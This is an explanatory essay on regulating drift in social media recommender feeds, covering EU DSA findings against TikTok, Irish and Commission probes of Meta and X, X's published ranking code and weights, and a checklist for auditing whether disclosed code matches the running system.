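The Commission has gone further in examining TikTok's recommender than any other platform's. It has issued several sets of preliminary findings, which are allegations the company can answer before the Commission decides whether to confirm them.

The findings of February 2026 concerned addictive design. Computer Weekly reports that the Commission objected to features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, which it thought could put people into "autopilot mode". It also thought TikTok's risk assessment had not adequately addressed how its design could harm users' physical and mental health. The Commission suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, add effective breaks and adapt the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them. Further preliminary findings, on the protection of minors,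 followed in July.

The European Commission's notice of 6 November 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a user interacts with a type of video, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission is concerned about videos on sadness, isolation or body image, which may be harmless one at a time.

According to a summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok did not adequately assess how its algorithm could draw people into such sequences, and that its safeguards don't work. It says that measures to diversify the feed do too little to reduce repetition, and that the "not interested" button may not change much because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to what users say they want. The Commission suggests relying more on stated preferences,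 no longer using viewing time as a signal, making the controls easier to find, and regularly testing the algorithm.

TikTok rejects this too. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that a spokesperson told Reuters the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted the platform's architecture. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

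The rabbit hole effect is a narrowing of one person's feed, which is not in itself behavioural drift, but regularly repeating the same test for it could reveal drift. TikTok could have a test account play five sad videos to the end, then count the sad ones among the next hundred. If the count rose from 20 one spring to 35 the next, the feed would be narrowing more than before. If TikTok redesigned the test each time, it would learn how the feed behaved that day but little about how it had changed.

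An order to drop a signal should also cover the metrics used to choose between variants in experiments. If TikTok disabled viewing time as a signal but still chose variants by time spent in the app, the change might accomplish little, even though it would appear as a clear, dated entry in any changelog.

### What TikTok's own assessment contains

In the assessment it published in 2025, TikTok acknowledges a risk but leaves readers unable to track it. Isola (2026) reviews the assessment section by section in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* Using the term "Concentrated Content", TikTok accepts that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may affect their well-being even if every video complies with its rules.

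TikTok then gives a single set of ratings to a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use and social comparison. It rates severity as medium-high, probability as likely, and overall risk as medium-high before mitigation and medium afterwards. Isola notes that the report gives limited information on what users see after a first video, including how often similar videos follow, whether they become more extreme, and whether such sequences keep people in the app longer.

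TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models meant to break up runs of similar videos. The report doesn't state how much repetition they allow, only that TikTok "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". This vagueness makes drift hard to study. If the limit rose from three similar videos in every 20 to six the next year, TikTok could describe both settings in the same words and give both the same rating.

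The evidence for the medium rating doesn't help either, because it is based on removals of videos that broke the rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges, whereas dispersion deals with videos that TikTok permits. As Isola points out, we can't tell from the removal figures whether someone is still getting a fifth video on the same theme. For the tools that users control, the report gives the number of people who use them but not their effect.

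These criticisms apply to the public report, and TikTok may have given the Commission more information. But the missing facts are not obviously sensitive, and they would fit in three lines: the permitted amount of repetition, the date it last changed, and the average number of similar videos in a row.

### Meta's feed choices

Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, supervises many platforms that have their European base there. In May 2026 it began investigating whether Facebook and Instagram let people choose their feed as freely as the DSA requires. The Irish Times' *Instagram and Facebook are being investigated over content recommender systems* reports that the regulator will examine whether users can easily find and change their preferred option, and whether "dark patterns" steer them away from a feed without profiling. Article 25 of the DSA prohibits interfaces that deceive or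 manipulate users. Meta denies breaching the DSA and says it has made substantial changes to comply.

This case concerns access to the alternative feed and won't produce a history of the main one, but it does affect how useful the alternative is for measurement. If an app makes the option hard to find, only unusually determined people will use it, and they will be even less comparable with everyone else. The operator should therefore record each change to the menu along with the number of people using each feed. Otherwise, a shift in use caused by a redesign could be mistaken for a change in taste.

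### The order to preserve X's documents

The Commission has come closest to requiring a changelog in its investigation of X, which it opened in December 2023. On 17 January 2025 it asked X for internal documents on its recommender and any recent changes to it, with a deadline of 15 February. It also ordered X to preserve documents on future changes to its algorithms until 31 December 2025 or the end of the investigation, whichever came first, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA*.

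In January 2026, after the outcry over Grok, the Commission extended the order to the end of 2026. According to Free Malaysia Today's *EU orders Musk’s Grok AI to keep data after nudes outcry* (2026), a spokesman said X now had to keep all internal documents and data relating to Grok, and described this as an extension of the earlier order on algorithms and recommender systems. It isn't entirely clear whether the extension also covers recommender documents unrelated to Grok.

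That may matter less than it seems, because X had announced a switch to a recommender based on Grok, and documents on the new recommender would presumably relate to Grok. Documents on the old recommender might not, and comparing the two systems requires both sets. Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* reports that the Commission has widened its older investigation to include the switch.

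A preservation order is valuable for studying drift because it covers small changes as well as critical ones and doesn't depend on the company's view of the risk. But X only has to keep what its staff write. If an engineer changes a weight without noting what she expects to happen, there is no record of her expectation to preserve. The order also applies to only one company, covers two years so far, and exists because regulators already suspected a problem. For most feeds, any such order will come after the period investigators would most like to examine.

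### Britain and China

Like Article 34, the UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to reassess their risks before making certain changes. The Act applies to significant changes to the design or operation of the service, which are likely to be more common than the critical ones covered by Article 34, so it should cover more launches. A large change of weights could reasonably count as significant. The Act still misses slow drift, because a platform can make many insignificant changes in a row, and because users and creators change without the platform doing anything.

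China requires companies to file information about their recommendation algorithms with the state, and part of each filing is public. A central register could be a better basis for studying drift than separate documents on dozens of websites, but its value depends on what the companies write. The public part of Weibo's filing is so uninformative that two like it, written five years apart, might be identical however much the ranking had changed. The state may learn much more from the confidential part, but outside researchers can't see it.

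### Box-ticking

The most common criticism of these duties is that companies meet them on paper without learning or revealing much, and there is good evidence for this. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, compared the first two rounds of published risk reports on elections and civic discourse and found no substantive change between them. Companies still mostly blamed "bad actors" for the risks. This is a serious weakness for studying drift, because a feed can drift badly without any malicious users.

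In a separate paper, Liberties and EPD complain that the reports give so little detail on mitigation that it is virtually impossible to judge whether the measures work. Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* calls Meta's assessment "rather formalistic" because it matches problem areas to the legal categories and then moves on to the company's safeguards. Vergnolle cites one of X's reports, which described child sexual abuse material as a highly adversarial area but still classified its dissemination as a "low risk item".

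This is a strong argument against how companies now write the reports, but a weaker one against requiring them. Liberties and EPD want the Commission to set a more consistent structure with specified data requirements. For tracking drift, the most useful requirement would be for each company to repeat a few measurements the same way every year. Companies could still choose measurements that flatter them, or improve the measured number without improving the feed. But they would find it harder to publish the same report twice, because readers would expect the figures to change.

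### Compelled speech

American critics object to such laws on First Amendment grounds. The amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. If ranking posts is editorial judgement, then a law that makes a platform explain its choices is a bit like one that makes a newspaper explain its front page. The objection is more serious if a company has to describe its own product as a danger to democracy or mental health, since it may disagree.

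Defenders of these laws can answer that governments routinely require businesses to disclose facts, and that giving a document to a regulator in confidence is different from publishing it. This answer is more convincing for plain facts, such as the date a model was refit or the weight its ranking gives a comment, than for entries that depend on judgment. To report that "distressing content made up 7% of recommendations", somebody has to decide what counts as distressing, and for "divisive" or "misleading" content that decision is often political.

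Companies have to repeat the government's opinion if the government sets the definition, but they can pick a convenient definition if they set it themselves. The second problem is easier to manage when measuring drift. A company can use its own definition as long as it publishes the definition and doesn't change it, because a trend will be visible even under a slightly odd definition that stays the same.

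### Regulators' influence over content

Disclosure can also give officials a way to influence what people see. In early 2026, the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee published a report accusing the Commission of pressuring platforms to change their moderation rules worldwide, as Computer Weekly notes. In September, the US government asked to intervene in support of X and Elon Musk's legal challenge to a separate DSA decision (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026).

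Even if parts of the accusation are wrong, informal pressure from officials carries a risk. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the Commission "effectively jawboned" companies (pressured them informally) into publishing risk assessments a year before the law required. That pressure led to more transparency, but officials could use the same method to ask companies to show less of some political view. The timing of the X order also gave critics an argument. Engadget's *The EU wants to know just how X’s recommendation algorithm works* reports that the order came after Musk had publicly backed the far-right Alternative for Germany before a German election, although the Commission said he was free to express his opinions.

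The danger is greater for some duties than for others. The order to X required the company to keep documents, not to change its ranking. The suggestions to TikTok go much further by naming a signal the company should stop using. A record of weights, refits and experiments gives a regulator little influence over particular opinions, but a monthly figure for each party's reach would give it a lot, especially in the weeks before an election.

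Leaving those figures out would also deprive researchers of the data they need to find out whether a feed had drifted politically. If regulators received the figures a few months late, they would be less tempted to intervene, and the delay would hardly matter for a trend over several years. Regulators could also publish their requests to platforms after a similar delay, so that outsiders could check whether a change in the ranking followed a request.

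## Checking the record against the running system

A company can keep every record the law requires and still describe a system that differs from the one its users see. An auditor needs to check, in this order, whether the record is complete, whether it describes the system in service, whether she can reproduce its measurements, and whether the promised updates happened. The order matters because there is little point in reproducing measurements of a system that nobody uses any more.

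X is the best public test case because it has repeatedly published ranking code and made promises specific enough to check.

### Is the record complete?

Twitter, now X, first published ranking code in March 2023. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing described the release as highly redacted and incomplete, though he saw no sign that the published parts were inauthentic. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, quotes him as saying that people would also need the model's features, parameters and data to understand the algorithm.

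In January 2026, X published code for its new Grok-based recommender. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* says that the ranking formula's weights, the training data and the final model appeared to be missing. In May, X added a small trained model with two layers. The accompanying notes (X, 2026) list 15 actions the model predicts, from likes to reports, and state that the score is a weighted sum, but don't give the weights.

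The weights became available on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for sharing a post by copying its link. The weights for negative reactions are much larger in magnitude, at −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post.

Some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day, X added a note explaining that the formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that this viewer will take the action, not by the number of people who have taken it. X also said that a report is, on average, over a thousand times less likely than a like. If the chance of a like is 5% and a report is a thousand times less likely, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012. A published weight is easy to misread unless the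 record also gives typical values of the quantity it multiplies.

The August release is much fuller than the earlier ones, but an auditor studying drift would still need more:

| Part of the system | What X has published | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking formula | The weights, plus adjustments for repeated authors and for accounts the user doesn't follow | Earlier values and the dates they applied |
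| Learned model | Training and serving code; a small trained model in May | The production model's parameters after each refit |
| Training data | Synthetic data for experiments | Real logs and the rules for sampling them |
| Filters | Visibility rules and many of the safety labels | The Grok systems that predict rule violations |
| Live settings | One configuration, with some values that depend on experiments | Which users got which values, and when |

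Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* gives X's reason for one of these gaps. The company withheld the Grok systems so that spammers couldn't use them to get around its rules. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the systems conflicts with what Elon Musk promised in July. The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026) quotes him as saying that X would publish its entire codebase after a security review. He gave no date, so the August release may be only a step towards that.

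Two releases can also differ without any change in the running system. The May notes list two main sources of posts: Thunder, which finds posts from accounts the user follows, and Phoenix, which finds posts from everyone else. Antipov describes a third in the August code, SimClusters, which groups users into communities. SimClusters was already in the 2023 release. X may have brought it back between May and August, or may have kept it running all along and left it out of the January and May releases.

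The programming languages make the second explanation more plausible. The May code was all in Rust and Python. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that about 24% of the August code was in Scala. Scala was also the main language of the 2023 code, and X is unlikely to have written that much new Scala in three months. An auditor who treated each difference between the releases as a change to the feed would probably record a lot of drift that never happened. Each release should therefore label every addition as new to the system or newly disclosed.

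### Does it describe the system in service?

Musk's July promise included inviting outside reviewers to verify that the published code matches what X runs on its servers. Before the August release, X gave some outside researchers early access, and ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that they trained and ran the Phoenix scoring system independently. This is good evidence that the published code works, but it doesn't show that X uses the same code to rank anyone's feed.

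An auditor can check whether X runs the code it published by comparing builds. She compiles the published code and computes a hash of the result, a short string that changes if any part of the program changes. She then computes the hash of the program on X's servers. If the hashes match, the programs are identical. This test only works if the company's tools produce exactly the same file every time they compile the same code. The program may also read its weights from a separate settings file, which the hash doesn't cover, so she also has to copy the live settings at times the company doesn't choose.

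Another way is to replay logged requests. The auditor picks 1,000 requests at random, feeds the stored inputs and that day's model parameters into the published code, and compares the resulting order with what users actually saw. If all 1,000 match, she can be 95% confident that an undisclosed rule affects fewer than about 3 requests in 1,000. (The general formula is 3/n for n requests without a mismatch.)

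A random sample of requests is likely to miss rules that affect only a few accounts. If a hidden boost for one politician changes one request in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has only a 9.5% chance of including an affected request. The auditor should draw a second sample from requests whose candidates included prominent accounts. This is an obvious precaution on X, which has long been accused of favouring its owner's posts.

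Users can also do a little checking themselves. In August, X began testing a page called "Under the Hood", where some users can download a summary of the labels that may have limited the reach of their account or posts over the past month. X chose the first group at random from eligible accounts at least a year old. A label that appears in the file but not in the published code would show that something is missing from the code. If the same volunteers saved their files every month, researchers could also see whether X was applying some labels more often. The file helps little in studying what viewers see, because it covers only the user's own account and posts.

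### Why the code can't reveal drift

Even if X's published code and settings match the running system and haven't changed for a year, retraining could still have changed the feed.

With X's weights, a predicted 0.1% chance that a user copies a post's link adds 0.02 to the post's score. If people begin copying links to angry posts more often, and the next refit raises the prediction for such posts to 0.3%, the amount added rises to 0.06. The extra 0.04 is as much as the post would gain from an eight-percentage-point rise in its predicted chance of a like. Angry posts would then move up the feed even though no one had changed the code.

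Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, makes a stronger version of this argument in the Leibniz-HBI piece. He says earlier versions of the code openly showed a preference for Musk's posts. He thinks X no longer needs to write in such preferences, because the new model has learned from users' reactions that anger keeps people on the platform, which favours right-wing populists.

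He may be right about what the model learned, but no one can confirm that from the code. The formula he was discussing had no published weights at the time, and the August weights penalise posts that viewers are likely to report or mute. To settle the question, an auditor needs the trained parameters. She could give last year's model and this year's the same user histories and the same pairs of posts, each pair made up of a calm and a hostile version of one post, and compare the scores. If the hostile versions had gained on the calm ones, she would have found drift in the model itself.

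If the company has kept last year's model, it could allow this test without publishing any parameters, by running the auditor's posts through both models under her supervision.

### Do the measurements reproduce?

X's releases contain few measurements, but some are specific enough to test. One is the claim that reports are over a thousand times less likely than likes, which anyone with access to the logs could check in an afternoon. X also wrote in its 2023 documentation that about 50% of posts in the feed come from the component that searches accounts the user follows, and that figure was still there in September 2025. Outsiders could compare it with a sample of volunteers' feeds, but the volunteers would have to resemble ordinary users, because people who follow few accounts will see fewer such posts.

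The test is more exact for the imaginary video service. According to its Reward Report, 4.7% of recommendations were distressing in June 2025. The auditor should first recalculate this figure from the stored sample with the stored classifier, and she should get exactly 4.7%. If she doesn't, somebody has changed the sample, the classifier or the figure.

She should then draw a new sample of 10,000 from the June logs. Two independent samples of this size will usually differ by less than 0.6 percentage points, so a result of 5.0% would be fine and 5.6% would need an explanation. This second test can catch a company that picked a flattering sample. Finally, human raters should label part of the new sample without seeing the classifier's labels, because both earlier tests would repeat any mistake the classifier makes.

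### Did the promised updates happen?

X let the 2023 code become outdated despite promising to keep it current, but it did make some updates. Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026) states that X never updated the code, yet Narayanan noted in his Knight First Amendment Institute analysis of the release that X had already updated the file of weights once. RepositoryStats' *twitter / the-algorithm* counted 30 commits, or saved batches of changes, by December 2024. A copy of the repository from September 2025 shows 31, only one more in about nine months.

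Musk's promise of a new release every four weeks is easier to check. He made it on 10 January 2026 and said the first release would follow in seven days. PPC Land dates its announcement to 20 January, which was three days late. If the four-week intervals are counted from that date, updates were due on 17 February, 17 March, 14 April and 12 May.

A third-party copy of the repository, made after the 15 May release, has three commits. If that history is complete, X had published at most two updates by then, when four were due. Three more were due before the 13 August release. X therefore missed its four-week schedule, although the May and August releases were substantial and the May release came with real notes.

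Commit counts are a rough measure because one commit can replace half the system or correct a spelling mistake, and a repository's owner can rewrite its history. An auditor should save her own copy of the repository on each due date and compare the copies. X's latest commitment is harder to check because it has no deadline. Kumari reports that the company plans further updates "over time".

X has also invited outsiders to suggest improvements. Its vice-president of product, Keith Coleman, said engineers would consider them, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X made a similar invitation with the 2023 release. By December 2024, it had accepted two suggestions through the site, and 191 were waiting.

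### Yearly audits under the DSA

Outsiders need X's cooperation to carry out most of these checks. Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions.

The auditor checks whether the platform meets its duties under the DSA, including those on ranking parameters, risk assessment and the feed without profiling, and whether it follows any codes of conduct it has signed. Her overall opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is anything other than "positive", she must recommend specific measures, and the platform then has a month to explain how it will carry them out or why it won't. The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but can leave out confidential information.

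These audits could cover the second check well, because an auditor can ask to see the live settings and compare them with the terms and conditions. But a positive conclusion about the ranking parameters means only that the platform described them adequately, so the video service could pass every year with the same two-sentence description.

The most obvious criticism is that the platform chooses and pays the auditor, who will probably want to be hired again. Defenders can reply that financial audits work this way too, and that the DSA adds safeguards. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, and can't sell any in the following year. It also can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules limit the crudest conflicts of interest, but an auditor who could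 earn fees for ten years still has a financial reason to stay on good terms with the platform.

A more serious problem is that auditors have no agreed standard for how much repetition of sad videos counts as an adequately mitigated risk, as accountants have for recognising revenue. Without one, an auditor may end up checking whether the company followed its own procedure. Auditors can fairly answer that they shouldn't invent the law, and the DSA lets them explain which elements they couldn't assess. For drift, they could largely avoid the problem by repeating the company's measurements each year, which doesn't require them to decide what level is acceptable.

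### Data for researchers

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data. The first covers data that is already public, such as posts and their like counts. Platforms must give eligible researchers access to this data without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible.

The second is for data that only the platform has. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that she belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses her funding and can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves her as a "vetted researcher", it sends the platform a request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if access would expose trade secrets or create a security risk. If it does ask, it must suggest an alternative.

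This second route opened on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect, so 2026 is the first full year of requests. The most useful request for studying drift would be for several years of monthly figures on what different groups of users saw, with the dates of ranking changes. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, so a study of whether a music feed has become duller would probably not qualify.

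The Commission found that X broke the rules on the first route, and on 5 December 2025 it fined the company €120 million in its first decision of this kind under the DSA. It found that X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, for example by scraping (copying pages automatically), and that X's application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The Commission also found X in breach because its advertising archive was slow to use and left out important information, including who had paid for an ad, and because its blue check mark was deceptive. X is challenging the decision in court.

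These findings make the code releases considerably less useful. X's code shows that the formula reduces the score of posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, but people need real feeds to find out how many such posts users see. CSMaP made a similar complaint in 2023, calling the first code release, combined with X's restrictions on researchers' access to data, little more than "transparency theater". The August 2026 release is much better, so the phrase now seems too harsh for the code itself. It is still a fair warning about publishing code while restricting the data people need to check it.

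### An auditor's checklist

Outsiders can check the dates of updates and, if they can collect feeds, some of the published figures. Checking the rest requires access to the company's systems, through an Article 37 audit or by agreement.

| Check | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| The record covers every stage of the feed | A log of the services that a real request called, each matched to a part of the record |
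| The record lists what it leaves out | A written reason for each omission, and confidential access for the auditor |
| The record states what the company rewards in practice | Decision notes for 20 randomly chosen launches, showing which metric decided each one |
| The published code is the code in service | Matching hashes on dates the auditor chooses |
| The published settings are the live ones | Copies taken from the servers without notice, including the settings for each experiment |
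| No hidden rule changes the order | A replay of 1,000 random requests and a second sample involving prominent accounts, with every mismatch explained |
| The learned model's changes are visible | Archived parameters from each year, scored on the same fixed set of histories and posts |
| Reported figures reproduce | The exact figure from the stored sample, and a new sample within the margin of error |
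| The holdout is intact | Group assignments that the auditor can recompute from user IDs, and logs showing which model served each group |
| Updates arrived on time | Copies saved by someone outside the company on each due date |
| The changelog is complete | An entry for each of 50 changes drawn at random from the deployment log |
| Update triggers worked | Recalculated monthly figures, with a dated entry and a named decision-maker for every crossing |

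To check the changelog, the auditor has to start from the deployment log and look for each change in the changelog. If she starts from the changelog instead, she can check whether the recorded changes happened, but she won't find the ones that nobody recorded.
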